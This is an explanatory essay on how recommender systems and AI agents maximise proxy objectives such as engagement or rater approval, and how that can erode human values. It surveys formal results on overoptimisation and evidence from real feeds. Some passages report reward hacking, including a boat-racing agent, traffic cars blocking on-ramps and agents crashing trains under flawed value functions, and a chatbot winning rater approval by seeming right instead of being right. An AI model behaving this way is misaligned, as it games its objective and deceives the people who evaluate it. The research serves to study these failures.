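# Proxy objectives, the erosion of human values, and emotional signals as an alternative

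## What is a proxy objective, and what does it mean for one to erode human values?

A recommender system is software that picks, out of thousands or millions of items, the few that a person sees next: the videos on a home page, the posts in a feed, the headlines in a news app. A video recommender does this by prediction. For each candidate video, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this viewer is to click, how long they will watch and how likely they are to reply. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight that its designers chose, adds up the results and puts the video with the highest total at the top:

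score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × expected minutes watched + w₃ × P(reply)

The total measures engagement, or observed use of a product, such as clicks, replies, watch time and return visits. It is also a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that designers have a system maximise instead of what they or its users value. The formula does not include what the viewer might value, such as an evening well spent or knowing how to fix a bicycle.

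An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A click counts for 1, each expected minute for 0.2 and a reply for 5, and two videos are candidates for the top slot.

| Video | P(click) | Expected minutes | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two commentators shouting about a celebrity divorce | 0.30 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.30 + 0.80 + 0.30 = 1.40 |
| A guide to repairing bicycle brakes | 0.20 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.85 |

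The system shows the shouting match. The viewer watches to the end, types an angry reply and goes to bed wishing they had watched the repair guide. Every prediction was accurate and nothing malfunctioned. Changing the weights would not help, because the shouting match scores higher on all three predictions and any positive weights would put it first. Only a new term could reverse the order. If the designers could also predict each viewer's answer to "was this worth your time?" and gave that prediction a weight of 1, values of 0.2 for the shouting match and 0.8 for the guide would put the guide ahead, 1.65 to 1.60.

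Real formulas look much like this one. The social network X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's documentation for its May 2026 release describes a model that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and a final score that is a weighted combination of those predictions. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so a user's displeasure lowers the score only if the user is likely to act on it. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives the relative weights for Twitter's 2023 release, but cautions that they come from a readme file taken at face value. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets whatever it said, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75.

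### Why designers use behaviour as the measure

Early recommenders relied on users' ratings. In the mid-1990s, GroupLens asked readers of the Usenet discussion forums to rate posts with a single keystroke, and Netflix started with star ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, which summarises a 2020 workshop of researchers, platform staff and journalists, recounts that most people would not rate everything they read or watched. Designers therefore turned to behaviour they could record without asking for ratings. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using each reader's click history.

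Clicks are an attractive proxy because they are easy to collect, arrive within seconds and are available for every user. Survey answers are scarce, because people do not open an app to fill in questionnaires, and the people who do answer differ from those who don't. Giving users their own controls has not filled the gap. Workshop participants who ran recommenders reported that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control. Engagement also suits the business, because a product that nobody uses fails whether it is funded by ads, subscriptions or philanthropy. Partnership on AI notes that engagement dominates recommendations even at public-interest organisations like the BBC.

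Engagement does carry some information about what people value. People often click on things because they care about them, and a long argument under a post is sometimes a good argument. Engagement misleads only when what people use differs from what they value, as with clickbait. Engineers at the platforms know this. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a large video-ranking system built around several competing objectives. It explains that clicking, rating and commenting do not individually reflect "true user utility", so the system estimates several behaviours and combines them into one score. Theorists use a similar phrase, true utility, for a function that scores outcomes by everything people care about. Nobody has such a function, so a combination of proxies is still a proxy, though it may be better than any of its parts.

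### Goodhart's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers put pressure on it to control something. In 1996 Keith Hoskin gave a version of the wording most people know, and in 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audit in British universities, put it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

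On a video platform, the collapse can happen in two ways. Suppose that before the platform ranks videos by watch time, people watch good ones for longer. A system that then searches millions of videos for the longest expected watch time will find many that hold attention for other reasons, such as a cliffhanger that never resolves. This happens even if nobody tries to game the ranking. The mix of videos also changes, because creators with ordinary ambitions learn what ranks well and make more of it.

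*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of flawed proxy objectives from inside and outside computing. Some students protect their grade averages by taking easier courses. In a boat-racing game, an AI agent trained to maximise its score never finished the race, but kept gaining points while going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. Anyone watching could tell that something had failed. The flaws of watch time as a proxy are harder to notice because it does reflect what viewers value much of the time.

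The adage is a weak guide to when harm will follow. It doesn't specify how quickly a measure decays or under what conditions, and some measures serve as targets for years without much damage. It takes further assumptions, which formal models include explicitly, to show that maximising an incomplete measure must lower the things it omits.

### Human approval as a proxy

Developers commonly train chatbots on a different proxy, people's approval, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they prefer. From many such comparisons, the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developers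 then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The reward model approximates the raters' choices, which themselves only approximate the quality of the answers. A rater in a hurry may well prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, so a chatbot can gain approval by seeming right as well as by being right. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues called this susceptibility to deception a notable failure of approval as an objective.

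### Three meanings of value erosion

Value erosion is the gradual loss of things people value, or of people's attachment to them, because systems optimise for something else. The phrase covers three different processes, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In the simplest kind of erosion, outcomes people value get worse while their values stay the same. A student still wants eight hours of sleep but gets six because her feed is most absorbing at one in the morning. She can report the loss herself. Researchers can look for it by comparing the sleep, mood or wellbeing of people who use a product with that of similar people who don't. Wellbeing here means how well a person's life goes for them, and pleasant feeling is at most one part of it.

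People's values can also change. Suppose a man talks mostly to a chatbot for five years and at the end no longer wants other company. Hendrycks and colleagues raised a version of this case when they asked how society should act if many people came to spend most of their time with compelling bots. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. Such shifts are awkward to study because people stop complaining, and a satisfaction survey might even record an improvement. Not every shift is a loss. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, point out that moral attitudes have moved on numerous issues within a few decades, and they consider it a danger if powerful AI froze one group's values in place. Calling a shift erosion requires a further judgement, for instance that the man would have refused the change had he seen it coming.

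Competition can also remove whoever protects a value that nobody measures. Imagine ten video platforms, one of which stops autoplay at midnight. It loses watch time, then advertisers, then its most popular creators, and after a few years it closes, leaving no platform that stops autoplay at midnight. No viewer's values changed, and the managers of all ten may have cared about sleep. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a related process called enfeeblement, in which organisations hand control to AI systems to keep up with one another, and people are left with little reason to acquire knowledge or skills. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Boeing as an example of similar competitive pressure in an older industry. Boeing made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep pace with rivals, and two crashes within five months killed 346 people. Regulators do inspect safety, so a value that nobody inspects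 would presumably fare worse.

A better objective would help more in some of these cases than in others. If a platform replaced watch time with an accurate measure of wellbeing, the student might get her sleep back. The same change might not help the man with the chatbot, who feels fine. The platform with the midnight stop already had a decent objective, but that did not save it because its rivals kept their own objectives.

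### The claim and the proposed remedy

The idea that AI systems might erode human values by maximising proxies has a short written history in this form. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that clicks and watch time "often leave out and work against important human values such as wellbeing." Watch time leaves out wellbeing by construction, but it doesn't follow that it works against wellbeing, which is an empirical question. For example, a gym that counts visits doesn't measure health, yet more visits probably mean healthier members.

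A year later Hendrycks and Mazeika listed proxy misspecification among eight hazards from advanced AI, alongside weaponisation, deception and power-seeking. They argue that systems that pursue goals need measurable objectives, and because human values are hard to measure, such systems will by default pursue simplified stand-ins. The result is merely disappointing when the system is weak, but could be catastrophic when a sufficiently powerful one pushes a flawed objective to an extreme. They label all eight hazards speculative, and cite the record of click and watch-time objectives as an early sign of proxy misspecification.

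The same paper introduced a questionnaire on which researchers explain how their work bears on existential risk. Mazeika, Tang and colleagues (2022) completed it in *How Would The Viewer Feel?*, where they wrote that future AI systems that are powerful optimisers "may erode many important values including wellbeing" if they simply maximise engagement, watch time or similar measures. Dan Hendrycks is an author of all three papers, so they represent one line of thought rather than three independent findings.

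The 2022 statement is about powerful optimisers that simply maximise engagement. Because it is limited to powerful optimisers, harm from present-day feeds is relevant evidence but does not settle whether it is true. The published formulas also do more than maximise engagement, since they penalise predicted blocks and, on some platforms, include terms for predicted survey answers.

As support, Mazeika and colleagues distinguish three things that economists often conflate: what people want, what they do, and how they fare as a result. They borrow a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a pill that is cheap, highly addictive and gives no pleasure. Anyone who takes it develops a strong desire each day and satisfies it, so the addict is doing very well if we judge by satisfied preferences. They also plot American happiness against income, showing that real output per person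 has more than doubled since 1970 while reported happiness has not risen. The pill example shows that people can satisfy their preferences without faring well. The happiness data are weaker evidence for erosion because they concern wealth rather than engagement, and they show only that a proxy failed to help, not that it did damage.

As a remedy, they propose teaching models how events make people feel, and they built two datasets of short videos with viewers' reactions as a start. They argue that emotions are a large part of the experience from which values derive, and that emotions reflect how events relate to a person's goals. A system that predicted emotions well could therefore provide "better proxy objectives" than engagement. To avoid a future of contented stupor, which they compare to *Brave New World*, they want such systems to promote varied emotions as well as pleasant ones. They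 discourage deploying models trained on their annotations, which came mostly from American crowd workers, and they acknowledge that predicting emotional responses could make persuasive media more effective.

A predicted feeling is also a proxy, a measurable stand-in for how a person's life is going, so Goodhart's law applies to it as it does to watch time. For the remedy to work, predicted feelings would have to track wellbeing more closely than engagement does, and keep tracking it after a capable system began to push them upwards.

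## Why does maximising an incomplete proxy drive down what it leaves out?

Maximising a proxy harms what it leaves out only when the things it counts and the things it omits compete for the same limited resource, such as the hours in an evening or the slots on a home page. At one in the morning a student can watch videos or sleep, so if a feed gets her to watch for another half hour, she loses half an hour of sleep.

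In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled this competition mathematically and worked out when it leaves people worse off.

### A model with a limited budget

In the model, L numbers describe the state of the world. Each number is an attribute, something people value and want more of. True utility, U, depends on all L attributes and rises whenever one of them rises while the others stay fixed. A cost function, C, also rises with every attribute, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible, so nobody can have unlimited amounts of everything. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

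The designers cannot write down U, so they give the AI system a proxy that counts only J of the L attributes. The system changes the world step by step, staying within the possible states, until the proxy reaches its maximum. The model includes no assumption about which steps the system takes, so the results apply to any optimisation method that eventually reaches that maximum.

By Theorem 1, if the system settles at a final state, every uncounted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were still above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would free some resources without changing the proxy. Using those resources on a counted attribute would then raise the proxy. The system would therefore not have reached the highest possible proxy score, so it could not have settled.

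Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community wellbeing (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers can measure revenue and, with some effort, engagement quality, so the proxy is A + B. The table shows one possible path that starts with high diversity and wellbeing, where no attribute can fall below zero.

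| State (A, B, C, D) | Sum of squares | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 100 | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 100 | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 100 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy increases with every row of the table. True utility rises at first, peaks at 20, and ends lower than it began. The rows after the peak show overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where true utility starts to fall. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising the proxy by about 0.1 while lowering true utility by almost 2.

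The turning point comes from the changing rate of exchange between attributes. Because an attribute's cost is its square, each further increase uses more of the budget. At the start, giving up a small amount of diversity frees enough budget for three times as much revenue. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the exchange is one for one. By (7, 7, 1, 1) giving up a small amount of diversity adds only a seventh as much revenue, but the proxy still rises because it includes revenue and omits diversity. These rates depend on what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, which is the utility added by a small increase in an attribute divided by the cost of that increase.

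### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 1 does not show that people end up worse off, because they might have cared very little about the attributes that hit their lower bounds. Theorem 2 gives a condition under which the loss outweighs any gain. Under that condition, for any level of true utility, however low, maximising any proxy that leaves out an attribute will eventually bring true utility down to that level or below, provided that the lower bound of an uncounted attribute is low enough.

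The condition is that, for every u, the set of states that are both feasible and worth at least u is compact. A set is compact here if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction, such as by trading one attribute for another, must therefore eventually reach a state that is infeasible or worth less than u.

The proof uses compactness to guarantee that, among all states within the resource limit whose true utility is at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the lower bounds allow it, the system can beat that score by further cutting an attribute the proxy leaves out and using the freed resources to raise one it includes. Any state with a higher score must therefore have true utility below u. Compactness is also necessary for the result. Where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which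 the proxy rises as far as it can while true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

Diminishing returns are enough to produce compactness, given some technical conditions. If each extra unit of every attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses, with the ratio shrinking towards zero, the trade must eventually become a net loss. Much of ordinary life has diminishing returns like these. A second hour of video is usually worth less than the first, and the hour of sleep it displaces is worth more when only five are left.

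The shared budget is the assumption most open to challenge. It requires that cutting any uncounted attribute always frees resources for the counted ones, but a gym that maximises visits cannot get more of them by ruining its members' health, because sick members stay at home. The model therefore fits a product when the product could score higher by giving its users less of something they value. It fits the effect of video on sleep well, but it fits the effect of video on knowing how to fix a bicycle less well, because a viewer can learn that while watching.

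### Lower bounds and starting points

Suppose the recommender instead starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), where true utility is 12. Maximising A + B still ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), where true utility is 14.1. Diversity and community wellbeing fall to zero, as Theorem 1 requires. People would have been better off at 20, but they are still better off than if nobody had built the recommender.

The philosopher Sven Neth makes this objection to Theorem 2 with a smaller example in the forthcoming paper *Against Proxy Optimization*. In the example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither value can fall below zero, and the possible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. A system that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world started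 at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it started at (2, 2).

The outcome depends on the lower bound on beauty. If beauty could fall to −10, happiness would rise only to 4.32 and true utility would drop to about −5.7. Compactness holds in all these cases, so it cannot be used to tell the harmful ones from the harmless ones. Neth argues that the condition is too weak in this respect, because it shows only that optimisation would be bad if lower bounds were low, and they might not be.

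He also finds it too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value. If utility can never fall below some level, then every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of these states is unbounded, because the definition of compactness ignores the lower bounds on attributes. Yet a limit on how bad things can get should not make proxies safe. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped curve keeps utility between 0 and 1 without changing the ranking of states. Maximising happiness still does the same damage, although compactness fails.

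Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every possible state with the highest true utility has at least one uncounted attribute above its lower bound. Given Theorem 1, a system that maximises the proxy then cannot reach any of these states. Actual Balance is stronger. It holds if some uncounted attribute is above its lower bound today, and every possible state in which that attribute hits its lower bound is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started.

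He illustrates this with a university department that maximises its publication count. Publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant might be worthwhile. But if the papers have no significance, no number of them makes up for it, and the department would have done better by changing nothing.

In the happiness and beauty example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), which matches what happens from each start. The recommender example shows that the condition is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with a true utility of 16. A state with no diversity but plenty of everything else, (5.8, 5.8, 0, 5.8), would have a true utility of about 17.3. Actual Balance fails because no single uncounted attribute is indispensable, but the system drives both uncounted attributes to zero together, and true utility falls to 14.1.

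Both of Neth's conditions require weaker assumptions about true utility than compactness does. Rescaling utility can change whether compactness holds, even if the ranking of states stays the same. Actual Balance needs only that ranking, and Minimal Balance needs only a set of best states, so someone who doubts that a single number could measure a good life can still accept either condition.

He also defines two measures of the utility lost by using a proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest achievable utility minus the final utility under the proxy, and actual proxy loss is today's utility minus that same final utility. For the recommender, ideal loss is 20 − 14.1 = 5.9 from any starting point. Actual loss is 1.9 from (2, 2, 6, 6) and −2.1, a gain, from (2, 2, 4, 4). On these figures, it would be worth sacrificing up to 5.9 units of utility to find out what people value and maximise that instead.

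Actual Balance is easy to accept for something like sleep, since no supply of good videos compensates for having none. It is harder to believe that a feed could reduce sleep that far, because people fall asleep, delete apps and have to get up for work. Neth acknowledges that a system's lack of control might prevent the failure, though he thinks it unwise to count on this. He also acknowledges that his results concern the long run. Calculating how soon the harm arrives would require further assumptions about the path.

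### A proxy that is wrong about one state

The proxies discussed so far leave out whole attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how much can go wrong when a proxy agrees with human values almost everywhere. In its set-up, researchers train an agent until its value function, which scores each state of the world, passes some test of similarity to the human one. They then deploy the agent, which optimises the world with a power, k, that can grow without limit. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, probability concentrates on the states that the agent's value function scores highest.

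A value function is called catastrophic if expected human value falls to the lowest value of any state as k goes to infinity. This must hold for every starting distribution and everything that fits the paper's definition of an optimiser. A weaker version, η-catastrophic, requires only that expected human value end up at or below some chosen level η.

Theorem 4.1 covers a world with a finite number of states, each scored between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if its scores differ from the human ones on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans don't value all states equally and score none of them a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least one divided by the number of states, which is enough to allow one wrong score. Such a proxy can copy every human score except that of the worst state, which it changes to 1, making that state the agent's unique favourite.

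Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction with a train approaching each. The humans want both trains to go straight on. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash.

| Outcome | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
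| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's scores are right in three cases out of four, but a sufficiently powerful agent still crashes the trains. Tolerating errors in a test becomes riskier as switches are added. Twenty switches have over a million combinations, and a test that allows even one error among them could let a catastrophic proxy through.

Theorem 4.2 covers the case where humans do score some states a perfect 1 and use at least three different scores. A catastrophic proxy must then score every perfect state wrongly, as well as the worst state, because otherwise some optimiser could choose a perfect state. The more outcomes people consider perfect, the more errors the proxy needs. In a world of 1,000 states with 50 perfect ones, it needs 51 errors, so a test that allows less than 5.1 per cent disagreement excludes it.

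Suppose the test requires that the two value functions differ by more than α with probability less than β. Theorem 5.1 establishes that when states vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy can pass this test for any α and β between 0 and 1, however small. The proof adds a spike to the agent's value function at the worst state and makes it narrow enough to pass the test.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues themselves describe the spike as not particularly natural, and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the value functions that training produces, which their model doesn't include. A learning system seems much less likely to acquire an error on one arbitrary state out of a million than an error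 that covers a whole family of similar states, such as videos that people watch and later regret.

The theorems also describe a limit. Suppose there are a million states, and all but one are worth 0.9 to both humans and the agent. The remaining state is worthless to humans, but the agent scores it at 1. Suppose also that the probability of each state is proportional to e^(k × the agent's score), where a higher k means more optimisation power. This is one of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues use. The chance of the worthless state is about 1 in 7,000 at k = 50, 2 per cent at k = 100, and over 99 per cent at k = 200. Good results at k = 50 therefore give little warning that the same proxy is ruinous at k = 200.

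*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how much information a proxy carries about the true reward. Unless that amount is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises the expected proxy reward causes a catastrophe. Under a further condition, though, some proxy with only a modest amount of information lets an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities improve on the present.

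Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, suggest judging what a model like this can settle by whether it contains the mechanism that an argument relies on. For example, a model with a stationary Moon can't be used to check the claim that a rocket will miss because the Moon moves. For arguments that extreme optimisation would lead to human extinction, their requirements include that a concept like "harm" must not be a basic ingredient of the model, and that virtually any part of the modelled world can be modified or dismantled. In the railway example, the harm of a crash is a number in a table, and the agent can only set two switches. The example can show how accurate a proxy would have to be, but not whether real operators could stop the agent in time.

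### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Cross and colleagues show that adding the missing attributes to a proxy may not be enough to fix it. They define a tradeoff proxy as one that rises with every attribute people value but may trade one attribute for another at different rates than people would. They call a state efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. When the possible states are bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some efficient state is worth η or less to humans. In their example, an AI restaurant manager values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but could still end up serving as many cheap, bad meals as the budget allows.

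If the recommender's proxy counts all four attributes but weights ad revenue a hundred times as heavily as each of the others, the recommender ends near (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), where true utility is about 10.3. The proxy that left out diversity and wellbeing reached 14.1. A platform that adds a wellbeing term with a tiny weight to its ranking formula may therefore do worse than one that omits wellbeing and balances the rest sensibly.

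### Proxies that only correlate with value

Some proxies don't count anything that people value for its own sake. Drivers want to get home, for example, and average speed is a useful measure only because it usually correlates with shorter journeys. Neth points out that Theorem 1 extends to such cases, since its proof requires the proxy, but not true utility, to rise with the attributes the proxy counts. If people value only x, the system maximises only y, and the two compete for resources, x still ends at its lower bound, and the correlation that made y a useful proxy disappears.

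*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines what makes a proxy hackable. Designers usually choose a proxy by picturing some ordinary pattern of behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy. A measure is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it can earn less true reward than the base policy.

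In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under normal driving. But the cars that learned to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved quickly while drivers on the ramps were stuck. The median true reward over five training runs fell from about −2,300 to −57,400. A policy for giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, trained on a proxy that put too much weight on the cost of insulin, did about eight times worse than its base policy. Maximising the proxy pushed true reward below the base policy's in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. Several of these were already known examples of this kind of failure, so the results show that the definition fits such cases, but not how often correlated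 proxies fail in general.

They also prove a lower bound on what happens to the true reward. With r for the correlation under the base policy, and gains measured in standard deviations, it reads:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions has moved from the base policy's, and is zero if the two are identical. If the correlation is 0.9 and χ² is 1, a proxy gain of more than 0.44 standard deviations guarantees some true improvement. If χ² is 100, the same guarantee requires a gain of more than 4.4 standard deviations. A correlation observed in ordinary use is therefore good evidence that a proxy gain reflects true improvement when the policy has changed little, but poor evidence when it has changed a lot. The bound is also a reason to penalise a system for moving too far from the base policy.

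### Errors with heavy tails

Even near ordinary behaviour, a proxy's reliability depends on how its errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true utility plus an error. What a very high score implies about true utility then depends on whether the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth has a heavy tail, so one billionaire can own more than everyone else in a room combined, whereas height has a light tail and nobody is ten times as tall as average.

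Suppose a chatbot answer's score is its quality plus an independent error. Quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the errors follow the same curve, an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of 5, and expected quality keeps rising with the score. If the errors instead follow a heavy-tailed curve (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), an answer that scores 10 has an expected quality of about 0.4, and one that scores 100 about 0.04, because very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors.

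Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns in general, assuming that errors are independent of true utility. If the errors have light enough tails and true utility has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises expected true utility without limit. When the errors are heavy-tailed and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected true utility eventually falls back towards what it would be without selection.

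The usual penalty on a chatbot's drift from its original model, measured by KL divergence, offers less protection than it seems to if the reward has a heavy tail. A chatbot could behave normally almost always but, with a tiny probability, produce an output with an enormous score. If that output scores above t and appears with probability c/t, it adds about c to the average reward. As t grows, the output becomes so rare that the penalty shrinks towards zero. The average reward can therefore be arbitrarily high while the chatbot is no more useful than before. Like the spike of Cross and colleagues, this example shows only that such a chatbot is possible. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would move away from the original model and raise the reward in other ways.

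They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. On text from a chatbot, the larger model's scores looked close to a bell curve. On random text, the larger model's results were ambiguous, while the smaller model's scores looked light-tailed. A direct search for text with extremely high scores found only modest scores on extremely improbable strings. This is reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a minute part of the possible text.

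If the error has a heavy tail, extreme optimisation is useless in this model, because true utility only returns to its average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. In the strong form, further optimisation does harm. This can happen without unusually heavy tails if errors are related to true utility. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case where large errors tend to occur when true utility is small. Optimising the measure then drives true utility towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, although tail weight alone would suggest the opposite.

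Kwa and colleagues suspect that a link of this kind explains why experiments find overoptimisation even with light-tailed reward models, and they concede that independence probably fails in practice. A shared budget can make it fail. When a cliffhanger keeps the student up for another half hour, watch time overstates the value of her evening by more than usual, and she also loses half an hour of sleep.

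## Has ranking feeds by engagement made their users worse off?

People often keep watching after they have stopped wanting to, so a platform can't tell from a long session whether the user was glad to have spent the time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

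### Watching longer than one wants

Their model splits each user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and each item has probability p of making it go straight on to the next one. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. While it is interested, it gets an average value of v from each item and gives up W, the value of whatever else it could be doing. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to it, but it can leave only when an item doesn't make the impulsive self continue.

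expected items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The terms with q cover the part of the session the user wanted, and the terms with p cover the part that came after. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness". Here is what happens when a platform raises p, with W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9.

| p | Items watched | Net value to the user |
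|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Each increase in p, up to 0.833, makes the user watch more but get less value overall. The platform sees sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only p, the setting that maximises watching always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

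Longer sessions can also mean that users are better off. Suppose the platform keeps p at zero and finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.9 to 0.933. The user again watches 15 items, but the net value is now 7.5. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish this user from the one who got nothing.

Real changes probably mix the two. Suppose v rises by 0.4 as p goes from 0 to 1, because moreish videos are also somewhat better. The user is then best off at p = 0.5, watching 11 items for a net value of 6. The number of items watched peaks at almost 19, near p = 0.9, where the net value is back to zero.

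In this model, the platform's designers try to make users happy. They fail because they treat watching as a sign that users value what they watch, so changing the business model alone wouldn't fix the problem.

In the model, the reflective self correctly forecasts the value of a visit and stays away when that value would be negative. Engagement ranking can therefore eliminate all the benefit of a platform, but it can't leave anyone worse off than they would be without the platform. Users could end up worse off only through something the model omits, such as misjudging how a visit will go, forming a habit that changes what they enjoy later, or staying because their friends do.

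### What it costs to steer the feed

A user could try to teach the system by refusing videos she would rather not see. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worth the effort. In his model, the system offers one of two kinds of item. The tempting kind keeps every user engaged for longer, but some users get more reward from the other kind. A user's reflective self chooses whether to engage with an item, and her impulsive self determines for how long. The system learns from these choices and recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

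Refusing a tempting item means giving up a small reward now for better recommendations later. When other people's behaviour pushes the system strongly towards the tempting kind, a user gains from refusing only if she looks far enough ahead:

planning horizon > r(preferred) / (r(preferred) − r(tempting))

The horizon is roughly the number of future interactions she considers, and r is her reward from each kind of item. She has to plan more than 5 interactions ahead if the rewards are 10 and 8, and more than 10 if they are 10 and 9. A user with a shorter horizon engages with the tempting items every time, and the system keeps recommending them.

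A button for signalling disinterest lowers the required horizon, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If the rewards are 10 and 8, pressing the button reduces the user's reward by 1, and tempting items hold the user's attention twice as long as the others, the required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system can infer their strategies. The button also helps only if people press it, and few users use the controls they already have.

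### The changes of 2012 and 2018

YouTube and Facebook each changed their ranking to try to bring it closer to what people valued. In 2012 YouTube began to favour watch time over views, because counting clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. Managers also set a growth target of a billion hours of watch time a day, which the company reached in 2016. The new ranking penalised videos that viewers abandoned after a few seconds, but in the two-selves model, watch time rises both when viewers are enjoying themselves and when they can't stop.

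In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", and predicted that the change would lead people to spend less time on Facebook. The new formula gave more weight to comments, reshares and emoji reactions, especially between friends and family. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published internal memos, copied by the former product manager Frances Haugen, in which Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and shares, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing since long before the company existed.

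The memos are good evidence of what Facebook's staff measured and feared, but weaker evidence of what the change did to users, because the effect depends on how the same users would have fared under a different ranking.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

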